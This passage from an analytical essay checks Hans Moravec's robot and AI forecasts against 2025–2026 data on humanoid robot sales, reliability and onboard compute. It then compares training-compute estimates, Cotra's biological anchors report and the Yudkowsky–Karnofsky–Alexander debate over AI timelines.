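Independent tests give lower numbers. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organized by Stanford researchers, teams entered programs to control a robot doing 50 household chores in realistic simulated homes. They could train the programs on 10,000 demonstrations by people, 200 for each chore. The winning program scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores.

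These results can't be compared directly because the chores and scoring differ. But none comes close to the six months of trouble-free work that Moravec thought customers would demand.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Moravec expected the robots to be as big as people, though not necessarily shaped like them. Most companies now trying to build a universal robot have chosen a human shape, or at least a human upper body on wheels, because homes and factories already suit that shape.

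Sales of humanoid robots are growing very fast from a low base. The International Federation of Robotics counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025. This includes only robots taller than 140 centimeters that companies bought for practical work rather than research or entertainment. The research firm Omdia, which also counts smaller robots and other uses, puts the 2025 total at more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). The market researcher IDC counts nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Buyers paid about $740 million for them, or roughly $30,000 each.

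Most of these robots do not do the kind of work Moravec had in mind. IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of them were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours in 2025. In the first half of 2026, research and education, performances and government data centers still accounted for 69%. In the data centers, people repeatedly guide robots through tasks to produce training examples. The first humanoids for private buyers are small, cheap ones for teaching children and keeping people company.

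Counterpoint Research also puts entertainment, data production and research at more than 60% of shipments. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that of about 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, or about 300,000 every six months. The number of humanoids actually working is probably below 4,000, because many are in trials.

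The International Federation of Robotics reports that most current uses of humanoids are specialized and "often require human teleoperation", in which a person controls the robot from a distance, but nobody publishes a reliable figure for how many humanoids rely on it. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid from 1X, in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout the chores. Neo took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

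In 1998 Moravec gave Hanson a reason to expect faster progress from robots than from ordinary computers. Computers can leave the difficult parts of a problem to their users, he said, while for robots "the hard parts are front and center". Companies that wanted to sell robots would therefore have to solve those parts. Remote operation lets them postpone this work, although it also produces the data they need to do it later.

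### The computers robots carry

Ordinary robot computers now far exceed the 20,000 MIPS that Moravec specified for the first generation in 2008.

He was less consistent about how much computing power simple navigation needs. In 2003 he thought the brainpower of a guppy, about 1,000 MIPS, would be enough for a robot to find its way around a workplace. He estimated that Seegrid's early vehicles had about that much. In 2008 he still recommended a guppy's brainpower but put it at 10,000 MIPS. He had also raised his figure for the weight of the fish's brain, from 0.01 grams to 0.1. Seegrid's tuggers were running on about 5,000 MIPS at the time, so his later estimate was higher than their job required.

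A good modern example is Jetson Thor, a computer that Nvidia released for robots in August 2025. The developer version costs $3,499. Its place among Moravec's generations depends on which kind of computing one counts:

| What the count includes | Speed, in MIPS | Highest generation it reaches (2008 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions on its 14 processor cores | About 150,000 | Mouse-like (100,000) |
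| Peak 32-bit arithmetic on its graphics cores | About 8 million | Monkey-like (5 million) |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | About 500 million | Humanlike (100 million) |

The first row assumes four instructions per clock cycle for each core. The last row is relevant to current robots because neural networks can use 8-bit arithmetic. By that count, Thor has five times the speed Moravec assigned to a humanlike robot, but its 128 gigabytes of memory are less than a seven-hundredth of what he allowed for the human brain. Robots with such computers still have trouble with the chores he expected of a lizard-like robot.

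It would be wrong to conclude that computing power was never the obstacle. The programs that now work best need far more of it than Moravec allowed. π0, the robot-control program from October 2024, typically receives pictures from three cameras and divides each into 256 patches. Together with the words of the instruction, that makes about 800 pieces of input, each of which passes through roughly 2.4 billion weights:

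800 × 2.4 billion × 2 ≈ 4 trillion operations per look.

π0 needs about 8 trillion operations per second, or 8 million MIPS, to process camera images twice a second. That is 400 times Moravec's figure for first-generation robots and more than his figure for the third generation. A 20,000-MIPS computer from 2008 would have taken more than three minutes to process each set of images.

Moravec's 20,000 MIPS might be enough for an efficient hand-written program, but nobody managed to write one. The method that replaced hand-written programs could not have run on an affordable robot in 2010, even if someone had invented it by then. His estimates for three-dimensional vision, also based on hand-written programs, had the same problem.

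### Why ability lags behind power

The robot's body was probably not the main obstacle. Moravec wrote in 2008 that existing arms were good enough for manual work and that the missing part was the brain. Researchers at Stanford supported his view that year with a robot called PR1, which slowly tidied a living room while a person controlled it remotely. If a person can do a chore through a robot's cameras and grippers, better software should be able to do it too.

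This argument applies only to chores that remote operators can do, and robot hands limit which chores those are. A human hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibers, while many robots have two-fingered grippers and judge their grip mainly by sight. People depend on touch more than they notice. When the neuroscientist Roland Johansson numbed a volunteer's fingertips, she took several times as long to strike a match, though she could still see her hands. Better touch sensors should help with jobs such as finding keys in a bag, but poor touch sensing can't explain why a robot fails at a chore that a remote operator can do with the same grippers.

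The scarcity of robot training data explains more of the gap, since robots do best where data are cheap, as in simulated walking.

A product must also be more reliable than a good demonstration. Nomagic, which makes robots that pick goods in warehouses, put its first vision-language-action model (VLA) to work at a large Swiss online retailer, where the robots run through nights and Sundays. But the company told Fortune (2026) that no VLA in use by customers, including its own, succeeds 99.9% of the time by itself.

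Even a 99.9% success rate would be far below Moravec's six-month standard. At that rate, a robot making 600 picks an hour would make a mistake about once every 1,000 picks, or every 100 minutes. To make only one mistake in six months of running day and night, it would need a success rate of about 99.99996% over about 2.6 million picks. In practice the standard is easier to meet, because a robot can try again after most failed picks and a person can deal with the rest. This works better in a warehouse, where one employee can cover many robots, than in a home, where people buy a robot so that nobody has to stand by.

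For now, reliability matters more than cost. Some families would pay $20,000 for a machine that did all the housework, since they already pay that much for a car. They are much less likely to pay it for one that needs a remote operator or fails at every second chore. For factories, the International Federation of Robotics lists high training and maintenance costs, missing safety standards and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles. A humanoid there has to compete with conveyor belts and fixed robot arms, which are less versatile but rarely make mistakes.

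The table scores Moravec's robot forecasts as of late 2026. The last column gives the confidence in each score, which is lower where the forecast's wording is vague or its date has not yet come.

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market utility robots | Before 2010 | Met, if robot vacuum cleaners count | Moderate |
| Person-sized robots that vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out garbage | 2010 | Missed by at least 16 years | High |
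| First universal robots (2003 version) | Perhaps 2020 | Missed | High |
| Self-navigating carts for workplaces | Before 2013 | Met on taught routes, with small sales | High |
| Self-navigating professional cleaners | Before 2013 | Partly met; wide use came in the late 2010s | Moderate |
| Affordable vacuum cleaners that map, recharge and empty themselves | 2008–2013 | Mapping and recharging on time, self-emptying about five years late | Moderate |
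| Laser sensors to fall only slowly in price | From 2003 | Wrong | High |
| Mouse-like robots that improve on the job | About 2020 | Missed as a product, though the method worked in laboratories | High |
| The same (2003 versions) | About 2030 to 2033 | Open, and looks reachable | Low |
| Monkey-like robots that rehearse in simulation | About 2030 | Open; parts work in research, but a complete robot by then looks unlikely | Moderate |

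## Adding training cost and uncertainty to the method

Moravec's 100 million MIPS is an estimate of the computing needed to run a humanlike program. It leaves out the computation needed to produce the program, which is far larger if the program has to learn. DeepSeek, for example, trained the model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Since 37 billion weights are active for each token, training took about

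6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

With the same amount of computation, R1 could write 45 trillion tokens, which would take 28,000 years at 50 tokens a second.

Moravec expected training to need bigger computers than use, so he assigned it to factory supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own. In his 1998 paper, he noted that speech programs already took months or years to train, but every customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Robots would likewise carry finished programs and "arrays of settings". This describes present practice well, though engineers now call the settings weights.

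The factor of 1,000 was much too small. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100 chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, one H100 is about four times as fast as Jetson Thor, the robot computer, so the center is about six million times as fast. Companies divide such centers among many jobs, but a single large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months.

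### Thirty years of a brain

The simplest way to add training to Moravec's method is to count the operations a brain performs while its owner grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so by his 1998 figure the total is

100 trillion × 950 million ≈ 10²³ operations.

A factory supercomputer 1,000 times as fast as a brain would finish this training in 11 days. If machines learned as efficiently as people, training would hardly have delayed Moravec's dates.

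GPT-3's training passed the figure for a human lifetime's worth of computation in 2020. The model has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ operations. AlphaGo Zero, a program that only plays Go, had used two-thirds as much in 2017 and was probably the first system to pass the lifetime figure.

Recent models have taken thousands of times more computation to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. But according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶.

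| System | Training compute | Human lifetimes, by Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 2 × 10²³ | 2 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1's base model, 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 33 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Up to 10²⁶ | Up to 1,000 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Nearly 10²⁷ | Nearly 10,000 |

GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but often got simple arithmetic wrong, so a lifetime of computation was not enough to reach human level with the methods of 2020. A higher estimate of the brain's power could mean that GPT-3 was trained with less than a lifetime of computation, but later models have passed even a high estimate. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than that to February 2025.

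The more likely explanation is that people learn from much less experience. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years, while GPT-3 trained on roughly 700 times as many. People also start with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning, and the lifetime calculation doesn't count evolution's contribution.

The lifetime figure of 10²³ operations is now cheap to reach. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed needs about 70,000 hours, which costs $140,000 at $2 an hour, a typical rental price in 2025. Many university laboratories could pay this, so the cost of one lifetime's computation is unlikely to explain the lack of a humanlike machine.

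### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to account properly for training in the forecast. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimates when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative" AI. She defined this as software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year.

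Cotra began, as Moravec had, with the brain. She took 10¹⁶ operations per second as her central figure for a neural network able to do the brain's work, a hundred times his estimate. She then estimated from the behavior of existing networks that one of this size would need about 10 trillion training examples. The remaining question was how much experience each example must contain. A program that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, but a program that runs a company might wait a year to learn whether a decision was good. The total is

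training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

| Length of one example | Training compute |
|---|---|
| One second | 10²⁹ |
| One day | 9 × 10³³ |
| One year | 3 × 10³⁶ |

Cotra got three anchors from three ranges of example length and added three more. One was the lifetime calculation. Another set the size of the network by the amount of information in human DNA. The last was the computation done by all nervous systems since they first evolved, most of it in tiny animals such as nematode worms. With 10²¹ of these animals alive at a time, each performing 10,000 operations per second, they would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations in a billion years.

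She gave each anchor a weight, with only 5% for the lifetime calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the six weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low. She then projected how much training a developer could afford each year, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The output is a probability of transformative AI by each year, which Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors* gives as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

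A probability distribution would have changed Moravec's forecast much less if he had considered only errors in his measurements. His estimate of the brain multiplies four main numbers: detections, instructions per detection, repetitions per second and the ratio of brain to retina. If each is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, some of them cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of

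3^√4 = 9.

That is about three doublings, or five years at one doubling every 18 months. But Cotra's anchors run from about 10²⁴ operations to more than 10⁴¹, a difference of 17 factors of ten, or 85 years at the same rate. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about how people will produce the software, which Moravec assumed would keep pace with hardware.

### One wrong growth rate

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The next year, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a version of the model in which AI helps with AI research, and got 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured since 2020, and got 2030.

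Alexander describes these revisions in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Developers' "effective compute" is the computation they can afford, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The earlier models had it growing 3.6-fold a year, while Crox's figure was 10.7-fold. Alexander says the forecast had to cross about twelve factors of ten. At constant growth this takes

- log(10¹²) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or
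- log(10¹²) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 or 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold Cotra had assumed. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 a new network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, a halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve than a narrow one with a clear test. Alexander argues that the newest models had more room for improvement, because researchers had already found the easy improvements for AlexNet's task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

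Her forecast of budgets was much better. The report expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. A reader replying to Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* compared this with 2022 forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

It is too early to call the 2052 median wrong by the report's own definition, because the world economy isn't growing at anything like 20% a year, and the report gave only a 10% chance that it could by 2031. Some readers still defend a median near 2050 for that reason. But Cotra has kept finding her expectations too low. In January 2026, the best measured AI could complete programming tasks that take an expert about five hours, with a 50% success rate. Her median forecast for the end of the year was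 24 hours at the same success rate. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in 2021 before most of these revisions, objects to the whole approach. He divides the problem into three unknowns: how much computing people will have, how much they will know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and human-level AI arrives when the rising supply of computing meets it, but forecasters have charted only the supply. He argues that the brain is evidence of how much computing evolution needed, and that engineers will work very differently.

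Moravec is the essay's leading example. The essay credits him with a 2010 forecast for AI that *Mind Children* doesn't contain, but the argument holds despite this mistake. Moravec could have been exactly right about the retina and computer prices and still have had no good reason for his date.

Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use electricity. He thinks they would find comparisons of computation just as absurd if they knew how brains use computation.

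Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that the two cases have different track records. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and had reached insect-like abilities when it used roughly as much power as an insect. Computation had shown a somewhat similar pattern. This is a fair reply, and Moravec's ladder of vision tasks is an early version of the evidence for it.

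But a brain-based figure can be about right and still be useless for predicting dates. DeepSeek's group of 144 chips draws at most about 100 kilowatts and serves 12,000 people, or roughly 8 watts per person. R1 therefore runs on less than half a brain's power per user, at about 4% of Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. Both figures are reasonable, but nobody in 1998 could have used them to predict that a model like R1 would appear in 2025, because that depended on the invention of the transformer and on how much companies would spend on training.

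Yudkowsky also defends Moravec against the charge that he overlooked something obvious. In 1988 researchers could not get better results just by training a larger network, so they had no reason to plan for enormous training runs. Even in 2007, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models, because nobody knew how to get better results from the same amount of computing by training one big model. This defense works better for *Mind Children* than for the 1998 paper, where Moravec distinguishes training from use but leaves training out when he calculates the date for human-level robots.

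His criticism of Cotra's treatment of algorithms has held up well. He found it unbelievable that someone with the techniques of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation AlphaGo used, which would follow if better algorithms simply halved the computation a task needs every two to three years. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the gains from better algorithms in language models depend on scale, which supports his criticism.

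His guesses about neural networks have held up less well. He suspected that a GPT-style model, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at around the level people then expected of GPT-4, but no such ceiling has appeared. He also doubted that "mixture of experts", in which only part of a network works on each token, would prove useful, but R1 uses it. In a way this supports his broader argument, since he had mentioned the technique as an example of a shortcut that could upset Cotra's calculation.

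### Upper bounds and what is left of the brain

Karnofsky's main defense of the report, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that it helps show when AI would be surprisingly late, even if it doesn't predict a date. He argues that if developers can eventually afford even brute-force trial and error, and have had decades to look for a less wasteful method, they will probably have found some way to build it by then. He concedes that the model assumes computing is the only obstacle and that developers would use brute force, and that both assumptions are probably false. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

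Yudkowsky answered that the bound holds only if the wasteful method works at all. That was a serious objection in 2021, but it is weaker after several more years in which larger training runs produced more capable models. Karnofsky's argument for an upper bound is therefore stronger now. His limits on reasonable opinion have not held up as well. He wrote that he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, but Alexander describes the mainstream range in early 2026 as the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a good part of that range is before 2036.

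A bound is also a much weaker result than Moravec wanted. It can justify preparing for AI by 2060, but not predicting that a $1,000 humanlike machine will arrive in a particular decade.

Alexander thinks the report held up fairly well, because no new paradigm had replaced neural networks, progress had stayed measurable, and correcting one or two growth rates would have produced a forecast close to current ones. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes this. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation per question. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*). *Contra* argues that this shift was just the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than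 hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

The change looks too small to count as a new paradigm, but it shows that training compute alone doesn't reliably predict what a model can do. Epoch AI's figures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* is more convincing about the anchors themselves. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest cancel out, so removing them barely moves the median. The essay compares this to an economic forecast that includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of helpful aliens. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the economist's other numbers. The computation done by nematodes has little to do with how hard it is to build a mind, even when it is averaged with a better guess.

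In the 2025 post, Yudkowsky called his 2021 critique "clearly correct in retrospect". That is mostly fair as a judgment on the anchors, but it is less clear that he was better at predicting dates. Readers pointed out that in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet, still open, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. He replied that his real answer to Cotra had been that nobody knew, and that he had called her dates too late only when pressed to say which way they were wrong.

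Forecasters who build on Cotra's work have since found an alternative to the brain as a basis for estimating how much compute is needed. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still projects the growth of effective compute, but its original design used the length of the programming tasks that existing AI systems can complete to estimate how much a fully automated programmer will need.
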